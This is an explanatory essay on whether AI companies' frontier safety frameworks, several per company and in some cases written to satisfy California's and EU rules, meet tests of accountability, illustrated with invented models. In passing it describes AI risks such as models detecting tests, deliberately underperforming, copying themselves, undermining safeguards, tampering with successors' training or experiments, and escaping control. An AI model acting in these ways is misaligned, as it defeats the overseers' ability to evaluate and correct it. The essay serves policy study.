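# AI companies' overlapping safety frameworks and whether they add up to accountability

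## What a frontier safety framework is and what accountability requires

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company says how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies have published these frameworks since 2023, at first voluntarily and more recently also because some laws require them. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Each company writes its own framework and usually judges its own compliance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore asked, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, what the documents commit companies to do.

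A frontier model is an AI model near the limit of what current models can do. It is also general-purpose, a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for models that perform a wide variety of tasks. The model learns its abilities from large amounts of data rather than having them programmed in one by one, so its developer finds out what it can do largely by testing it. A model that has learnt enough biology to help a doctoral student may also have learnt enough to help a terrorist, and the developer cannot tell from the design alone.

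Companies test models before release because some mistakes are hard to undo. Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt, can strip out its training to refuse dangerous requests. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them or a thief has taken them. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell test settings apart from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability.

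### One model's path through a framework

Stelling and colleagues divide the work of a framework into four parts: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. A fictional model called Heron, with invented test figures, can show how the parts connect.

Heron's developer starts by listing the ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, which are usually called threat models. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common ones in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by a nonprofit that works on testing AI models. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would weaken that protection by making expert help available to anyone with access to the model.

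The developer then sets a capability threshold, a specified level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards once the model reaches it. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

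Nobody can measure that directly, since the experiment would require volunteers to build and release the weapon, so developers use substitutes. The cheapest are exam questions for the model. More realistic tests give novices laboratory tasks like those a weapon-maker would face, but with a harmless organism. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only, for instance, a search engine. Suppose 12 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task with Heron's help, and 4 of another 50 complete it without Heron. Heron would then have raised the success rate from 8% to 24%, an uplift of 16 percentage points.

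A result like this can understate or overstate Heron's ability. It might do better with different prompts or extra tools, so the testers have to work hard to draw out its best performance. Or it might be repeating an answer from its training data, and fail on a fresh problem. Failing an easy test is also more informative than passing one. A model that fails a biology exam is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but passing doesn't show whether it is one.

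The developer must now compare the result with the threshold. The laboratory task covered only a small and harmless part of making a weapon, so 12 successes in 50 neither show that Heron has crossed the 10 percent line nor rule it out. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the company acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has passed it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did something similar in 2025, applying heightened safeguards as a precaution because they had seen early warning signs or could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

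A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Heron's developer might train the model to refuse requests about pathogens, have another AI system watch for such requests, and vet the customers who get fuller access. The company also has to protect the weights from theft. To test these safeguards, it can bring in a red team, people who try to break through them. If the red team finds nothing, that is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

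Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. To estimate it, a company might assume that two people a year will seriously try to use Heron to make a weapon, that the safeguards will fail to stop 5 percent of such attempts, and that Heron's help raises a person's chance of success by 16 percentage points, as it did in the laboratory. Multiplying 2 by 0.05 by 0.16 gives 0.016 extra attacks a year, or one in about 60 years. Without safeguards, the figure would be 0.32, or roughly one every three years. All of these inputs are uncertain, and the 16 points come from a harmless stand-in, so nobody should rely on the result.

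Even with a good estimate, the company needs a risk tolerance to decide whether one attack in 60 years is acceptable. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk the company will accept, stated as likelihood and severity. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders have trouble examining a tolerance set this way. Explicit numerical limits are common in aviation and nuclear power but rare in AI companies' frameworks.

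The executives, or whichever committee has the authority, then decide whether to release Heron, offer it to a limited group, hold it back until the safeguards improve, or stop developing it. If they release it, the company will normally publish a system card, a report covering the model's test results, its safeguards and some basic facts about its training. The work continues after release because attackers find new techniques, and a safeguard that held in March may fail in June even though the model has not changed.

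### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties the test to the safeguard by promising that "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". If Heron can guide a novice to a weapon, the company will offer it only in settings where determined users reliably fail to get that guidance, and will keep the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot yet meet these conditions should neither release nor store such a model. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

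The promise appeals to people partly because they can agree on it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year will think the safeguards are coming soon, while someone who never expects them will think the company has committed to little more than some tests. The promise also gives the company's security and safety teams a target to plan for, which matters if models gain dangerous abilities quickly and the defences take years to build.

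Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, acknowledges its limits. Nobody can fully rule out that a model has the ability in question. The approach suits sudden disasters that a company can prevent but is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wrote that in the long run the scheme would need regulation and qualified outside auditors. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page, he has since joined Anthropic, a leading developer, and works on the design of its framework, so he has an interest in the matter.

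### What accountability means

When promises need outside backing, the backing people usually name is accountability. They use the word loosely, for openness, responsibility or good conduct in general. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the European Union, gave it a narrower meaning.

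He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences depending on the judgement.

The duty matters because an actor that is free to give any account it likes, or none, is only providing information. The duty need not be legal. Bovens allows for accounts that organisations give voluntarily, from a sense of moral obligation to the public, but he doubts that such arrangements always amount to full accountability, because the power to judge and punish is often missing.

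Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, even if no one ever imposes it. He counts a ruined reputation as a consequence, as well as fines and prison, and the consequence need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failing may depend on parliament to act on it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this scheme to AI and says more bluntly that accountability requires a sanction.

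Kun uses the historical example of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that bound the king of England to a list of articles. The barons were to elect 25 from among themselves to make sure he kept to them. If four of the 25 learnt of a breach, they could demand redress from the king, and if he gave none, the 25 could use force.

### Four tests

A forum that passes judgement needs something to judge by, and Bovens's definition leaves this implicit. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, put it first. Accountability, in their analysis, takes standards that the actor should meet, information that lets others apply those standards, and the power to attach a cost to failure. Their list and Bovens's forum together yield four tests for a safety framework:

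- **Standard:** Is the commitment clear enough that someone could show the company had breached it?
- **Information:** Can people outside the company find out what it actually did?
- **Judge:** Does someone other than the company decide whether its conduct met the standard?
- **Consequence:** Does the company stand to lose anything if it did not?

Magna Carta, as written, meets all four requirements. A company's promise to pause development "as appropriate" fails on the standard, because the company decides what is appropriate and so can never break the promise. Stelling and colleagues found wording of this sort in most of the frameworks they studied. By contrast, anyone who knows the dates can check a promise to give an outside laboratory three weeks with every new model before release. Such a promise can be meaningful even if the company wrote it itself. Buchanan and Keohane count it as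 a serious mark against an institution when its behaviour departs grossly from its own professed procedures. But a clear standard that a company writes for itself can still be too low, and the company might meet it while exposing everyone else to great danger.

Information is hard to get because insiders nearly always know more than outsiders. It has to reach the people who will judge, without undue expense or effort and in a form they can understand, and they need a motive to use it. A refusal to supply it is also informative. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who would sensibly assume the worst if the seller refused to let an independent mechanic inspect the car.

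The judge has to be outside the company because the company is the actor being judged. Bovens's forum can be a superior within an organisation, so a safety committee can hold an engineer to account, but when the company itself breaks a promise, the committee is part of what needs judging. It also matters whom the judge represents. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which was highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that accountability did little for the people its rules affected. Similarly, an AI company can answer to its investors every quarter while the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say.

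As for consequences, Grant and Keohane (2005) point out in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* that accountability always works after the fact, although the expectation of a penalty can deter an abuse beforehand. A penalty imposed after an engineered pandemic would come far too late. To be useful, it would have to follow an earlier failure, such as a skipped test or a missing safeguard. A framework could help because it turns precautions into promises, so a company that skips one has broken a promise even if no one has been hurt yet.

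An arrangement can pass the tests and still be inadequate. Bovens treats whether accountability exists as a yes-or-no question and how good it is as a matter of degree, so a trivial fine might meet the definition without changing how a company behaves.

Transparency contributes to only one of the four, information. The *AI Accountability Policy Report* from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes a chain in which disclosure supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. Suppose Heron's developer has promised that an outside red team will test every model before release, and an appendix deep in Heron's system card discloses that time ran short and the test was never done. The company has been transparent, and journalists may write about it for a day or two. But if nobody can demand an explanation and the company loses nothing,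 it has not been held to account. It would be held to account if an inspector with the same page could summon the executives, reject their excuse and stop sales of Heron until the red team had finished.

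## Why each company writes its own framework, and why some publish two

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind came third, and the earliest version listed on its *Frontier Safety* page is dated 17 May 2024. Each of the three chose its own risks, thresholds and vocabulary, though Anthropic said a year after its first version that its goal was to offer an example that might inspire other companies' policies.

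### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk in advance, keep their models' risks below those thresholds, and publish a framework explaining how. The UK government, which secured the pledge with South Korea, said that in the extreme case the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

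The companies also promised to be "accountable", but in a narrow sense. Under that heading of the text, which *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces, they agreed to keep reviewing their internal governance, assign responsibilities and provide enough resources. A separate heading covered openness to outsiders. No outside body received the power to judge whether a company had kept its commitments, so the companies, the actors in Bovens's terms, had no forum to answer to.

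The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations joined later, and METR puts the total at 20. Twelve of them published a framework. METR (2025) had counted twelve by March 2025 and listed the same twelve that December, so the Paris deadline seems to have prompted a burst of publication that then stopped.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six had published nothing that METR counted: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Those three were the only Chinese signatories, so as of December 2025 no Chinese company had produced the framework it promised. DeepSeek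 and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had never signed. The commitments carried no penalty for failing to publish.

### Frameworks required by law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union (EU) asks for a similar document in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act. Under all three, each company writes its own text.

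Some companies adapted the framework they already had. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) began as a response to the Seoul commitments. In February 2026 Microsoft revised it to match the scope of the new rules and added two risks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. The company has not yet set thresholds for either risk and says it is still studying how to evaluate them.

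xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published three versions in less than a year. xAI (2025) called the first, in August, a Risk Management Framework. It renamed the document on 31 December, the day before California's act took effect, and in that version xAI (2025) declared that it complied with the act. The June 2026 version no longer contains the declaration. In it, xAI (2026) cites the EU's Code of Practice instead. The newer text probably serves as the company's Californian framework too, but a reader has to infer that.

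Meta also revised and renamed its framework, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept its name. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from the Paris summit, and no later version is known.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead added a second document. Each now has a voluntary framework and a compliance framework, which it wrote to satisfy the law. The table below gives the latest known version of each document as of July 2026. METR's record from December 2025 is the most recent evidence for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the five smaller publishers, and the companies without a framework.

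| Company | Document | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (compliance) | First published December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Version 2, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
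| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Listed December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Listed December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Listed December 2025 |
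| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Listed December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Listed December 2025 |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | None | As of December 2025 |
| Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | As of December 2025 |

The titles are a poor guide to the documents' purposes. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a "Frontier Governance Framework", but OpenAI's is a compliance document that accompanies a separate voluntary framework, while Microsoft's serves both purposes.

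### OpenAI's two frameworks

When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal duties. OpenAI writes in the introduction that the two frameworks overlap and together describe its practices. It designed the new one to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the older one covers cases where its practices go further. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the computing-power thresholds that determine which models the laws cover.

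The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show how OpenAI's two frameworks overlap. The Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model "High" if it gives a novice enough help, relative to the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat. OpenAI's compliance framework defines Tier 2 in almost the same words, and its Tier 3 corresponds to "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework.

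OpenAI's promises for those levels are less alike. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's compliance framework has no equally explicit rule for Tier 3. It lets development continue where the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

Suppose a leaked memo reveals that OpenAI kept training a model after it reached Critical for biology, even though the safeguards were unfinished. A journalist wants to know whether the company broke a binding promise. It broke the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has named its separate compliance framework as the one that applies under California's act. The journalist therefore has to translate Critical into Tier 3 and check whether the model is large enough for the act to cover it. OpenAI applies the processes in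 its compliance framework to models it has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. A biological risk in a model still in training seems to fall outside both categories. The journalist would probably conclude that OpenAI had broken its promise in the Preparedness Framework but had not breached its compliance framework.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. OpenAI's compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. A regulator might argue that this reference, together with the statement that both documents describe the company's practices, makes part of the voluntary framework enforceable. OpenAI could answer that it cited the appendix only as background reading.

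OpenAI describes its compliance framework as the public summary of a further document for Europe, the "Safety & Security Framework", which implies a fuller text that the public can't read. The responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited in Europe and OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic separated legal compliance from voluntary policy earlier and more sharply. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the document would be used to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance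 frameworks.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legally required compliance framework each appear to cover risks that the other doesn't, so someone who read only one would miss part of what the company says it assesses. In a July 2026 summary, Anthropic lists thresholds in the voluntary policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, but the summary doesn't list automated research among the framework's subjects.

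Separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy also weakens an argument Anthropic made for the California act. Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew, but that protection covers only the commitments in a company's compliance framework. Two months after making the argument, Anthropic completely rewrote its voluntary policy. It did so openly and published its reasons, but the legal duty to follow a published framework did not apply to that policy.

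A voluntary framework can still include checks on compliance. Anthropic's employees have an anonymous channel specifically for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the trust that elects some of the company's directors can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The policy may therefore constrain the company even where a regulator cannot enforce it.

### Why the companies are the authors

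The usual defence of self-written frameworks is that developers know their models best. They run the tests and see the unreleased versions, and in 2023 few people elsewhere had tried to measure these dangers. That is a good reason to involve developers, but a less convincing reason to leave them in sole charge, partly because governments hold some of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

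The companies have also relied on one another and on outside help. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework. Google DeepMind cites METR, OpenAI and both of Anthropic's frameworks among the texts that informed its own. METR (2025) has released an example framework, with placeholder sections, that any company may copy.

xAI's June 2026 framework contains two consecutive sentences on residual risk that match OpenAI's compliance framework word for word. OpenAI had published its version a month earlier, though both may have drawn on a common source. In one of those sentences xAI undertakes to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document has a section setting out such tiers, and xAI's has none. It is hard to credit that passage to a developer's special knowledge of its own models.

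Speed is a better argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone. No legislature could amend a statute that often, and a threshold that lawmakers set in 2023 would look odd by now. This is a reason to keep thresholds out of statute, but companies don't have to be the ones who set them, because a regulator or standards body with enough staff could also revise a document several times a year. Anthropic itself seems to regard the present arrangement as second best. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

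Reputation probably explains why companies with little to say about catastrophic risk published frameworks anyway. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing one, most of them after signing a public pledge in front of governments. The pressure was uneven, since at the deadline eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework that METR would count.

A company might also publish a framework to head off stricter rules. None has said so, and their documents can't settle their motives. The laws came anyway, and they were based on what companies were already doing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including California's. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. For federal law, it proposed requiring companies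 to make their safety practices public, without fixing the technical methods they use. A law of that kind requires little new work from a company that already has a framework, and it lets the company keep writing its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a second framework for a different reason, which is at least partly legal exposure. Once a law requires a company to follow its published framework, breaking any promise in it could be a violation. The company therefore has a reason to put only what the law demands in the enforceable document and its ambitions in another. The timing fits this explanation, since neither company had two frameworks before there were such laws. So does the role of OpenAI's legal department, which oversees changes to the compliance framework and decides which updates it needs.

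Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most important measures and not expand it to cover every obligation. OpenAI says it wants the Preparedness Framework to keep developing along with the science. Neither company gives liability as its reason. Both explanations have some merit. A company that could face a penalty for missing an ambitious goal might stop publishing such goals, and the public would then know less about its aims. The drawback is that a regulator will find the most far-reaching promises the hardest to enforce.

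Google DeepMind and Microsoft each publish only one document, so the law evidently doesn't require two. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to copy it. But if every sentence in a single document carries legal risk, the company has a reason to keep every sentence vague. The commentary also criticizes Google DeepMind's framework for not specifying who can block a deployment and for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed".

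## Which risks and which models the frameworks cover

Before a company can test a model against its framework, it has to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic, which routes to that harm it will monitor, and which of its models it will test. Companies have made these decisions differently, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each even made different decisions in their own two documents.

### How much harm counts

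California's act has the most exact definition of the risks it covers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step seems to fall outside the definition, because a human is supervising.

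OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its compliance framework, but counts only deaths, not injuries. That framework also covers models that only help human attackers carry out large cyberattacks. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar, defining severe harm in a footnote as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the bar is 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

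Suppose a model acting on its own hacks into several factories and destroys $5 billion of equipment without hurting anyone. That would be a catastrophe under California's act and OpenAI's compliance framework, but it would fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

Whether the other companies' frameworks cover the factory attack depends on how one reads words such as "severe" and "devastating". Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe" but doesn't define either with a number. Anthropic's voluntary policy gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophe, so $5 billion of broken machinery is probably too small to count. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says a catastrophic outcome must be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. But its list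 of such outcomes includes a cyberattack that causes "significant financial loss", and its example is an intruder who holds a single company to ransom or steals its most important intellectual property. The factory attack would easily fit that description, and much smaller attacks might too.

These numerical differences matter less for biological weapons than they appear to, since a model that could help someone kill 51 people with a pathogen could probably help them kill thousands. They matter more when a company decides which risks to include in its framework.

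### Which risks get in

OpenAI tracks a risk under the Preparedness Framework only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta has four similar criteria, and OpenAI acknowledges drawing partly on them.

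Criteria like these keep the list short enough for a company to act on. They also exclude harms that build up slowly, which Meta concedes can be catastrophic and says it handles elsewhere. Requiring a risk to be measurable is more problematic, because a risk can be serious before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI's Research Categories cover several such risks, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, copy themselves to other computers or undermine their safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these abilities but has set no capability thresholds for them.

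The table below compares the risks in ten documents. "Early" means the company lists the risk but describes its work on it as research or exploratory, or has not yet set a threshold. A dash means the risk is not among the listed categories. The entries for xAI, Amazon and NVIDIA, along with Microsoft's older categories, come from METR's December 2025 comparison. xAI has since replaced its framework, so its row may be out of date. The row for Anthropic's compliance framework follows Anthropic's December 2025 description. The company's July 2026 summary adds harmful manipulation.

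| Document | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Early | Yes | Yes | Early | – |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Early | Yes | Under loss of control | Early | Early |
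| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early |
| Meta | Yes | – | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | – |
| xAI (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early | Early |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |

All ten documents include chemical and biological weapons, and all but Anthropic's voluntary policy have a category for cyberattacks. Anthropic does cover cyberattacks in its compliance framework, and in a policy proposal Anthropic (2026) named offensive cyber operations among four risks that the law should require developers to test for. Only NVIDIA, among the companies in the table, has a category for large-scale unlawful discrimination.

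A "yes" in the same column can also mean different things. Under loss of control, Anthropic covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, such as a model inside an AI company tampering with the training of its successors. Meta asks whether its own controls still work, in particular whether it can evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. OpenAI's compliance framework includes autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, much as California's act does. A model that quietly stole money from customers' accounts would fit OpenAI's definition, but probably not the one in Anthropic's voluntary policy unless the theft was a step towards something far worse.

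### The case of manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It then announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI wrote in the framework itself that it made the change because persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society.

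The first reason follows from the definition. A company that measures harm in deaths and dollars will have trouble counting a rigged election, however serious, because it has no death toll and no obvious financial cost.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as one of the four risks in its compliance framework, with election interference and influence operations among the examples. It probably did so because of European law. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice. The EU's concept of systemic risk also covers risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole, while California's definition of risk includes nothing comparable.

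OpenAI has committed to very little on manipulation. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three categories, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It says this is because manipulation is new as a systemic risk, which is a strange explanation from a company that had tracked persuasion until the year before. OpenAI makes a better argument when it says that monitoring after release suits these risks more than testing before it, since an influence operation may be visible only in how hundreds of accounts behave together.

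Still, a company can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. Google DeepMind also calls its work on manipulation exploratory, but it has set a capability threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. An outsider can at least ask Google DeepMind whether a new model has reached that threshold, but can't ask OpenAI the same question because it hasn't set one.

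Meta has no category for manipulation, but it puts mass scams under cybersecurity, including those in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust. A model skilled at winning strangers' trust and defrauding them would therefore be a cybersecurity risk at Meta and might be a manipulation risk at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not cover the model unless its other abilities qualified it.

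### Which models count

The laws sort models mainly by computing power. California's act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice applies to models with systemic risk. Developers can count operations and inspectors can check the count, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger because a developer with better methods can get more ability out of a smaller training run.

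OpenAI's compliance framework takes its scope from the two laws, while its Preparedness Framework looks at what a system can do. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and any AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier. It expressly includes significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases. A test based on capability follows the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had wrongly left a model out.

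Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model requires, among other things, that its general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. An earlier version of Meta's framework similarly applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. With a relative test, the standard rises as models improve, so a new small model could fall outside the definition today even though it matches a model that counted as frontier a year ago. Google DeepMind says it may also check models that aren't at the frontier, but doesn't promise to. Anthropic's policy proposal would cover models according to their capabilities and use revenue and spending cut-offs to capture very large developers.

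Companies also differ in how they treat models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI says that releasing an existing model's weights can bring the model back under its Preparedness Framework, and that its tests should then account for attackers who retrain the model. Meta would update its published report if it moved a model from closed to open release. Google DeepMind allows itself more discretion. When one of its models reaches a threshold, the company can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, but it doesn't specify how it would compare the two.

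A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, covered monitoring and containment during and after training. In both announcements OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, which covers more of the company's internal activity than its compliance framework does.

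### A small model used only inside the company

Suppose a company has a model called Wren, which took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and so falls below both legal cut-offs. Engineers there use Wren to design and run AI experiments, which it does better than any model the company sells. Customers will never have access to it. The safety team worries that Wren could speed up research so much that no one can keep up with checking the results, or that it could tamper with the experiments.

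If OpenAI had built Wren, the company's compliance framework would not apply, because the model is too small. A larger Wren might be covered because the possible tampering could be a way around oversight, but probably not because of the speed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks AI self-improvement as a risk, would apply to Wren at either size if the Safety Advisory Group agreed that Wren substantially advanced the frontier.

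Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for frontier models under the same kinds of law, so it would presumably not cover Wren either. Its voluntary policy has no computing cut-off. Anthropic promises to include an internal model in its risk reports if it decides the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already reported. If the model is already in internal use, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. Anthropic makes the decision itself, but it would have to count Wren as such a model if it let Wren do large-scale research with full autonomy.

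Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model requires a wide range of abilities, so Wren might not qualify. If it did, using it to automate AI research would be a "high-risk internal deployment", and if Wren had reached a relevant threshold, the company would have to find the remaining risk acceptable before using it this way. But Google DeepMind commits to a full capability assessment only before a model's first external deployment, and Wren will never be deployed externally. The company would have to notice some other way that Wren had reached the threshold, perhaps from how fast its own research was going.

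Meta promises to regularly assess the risks of using its frontier models internally and to give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It publishes its preparedness reports when it releases a model. If Wren belonged to Meta, a regulator might hear about it, but the public probably would not.

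## How the frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities

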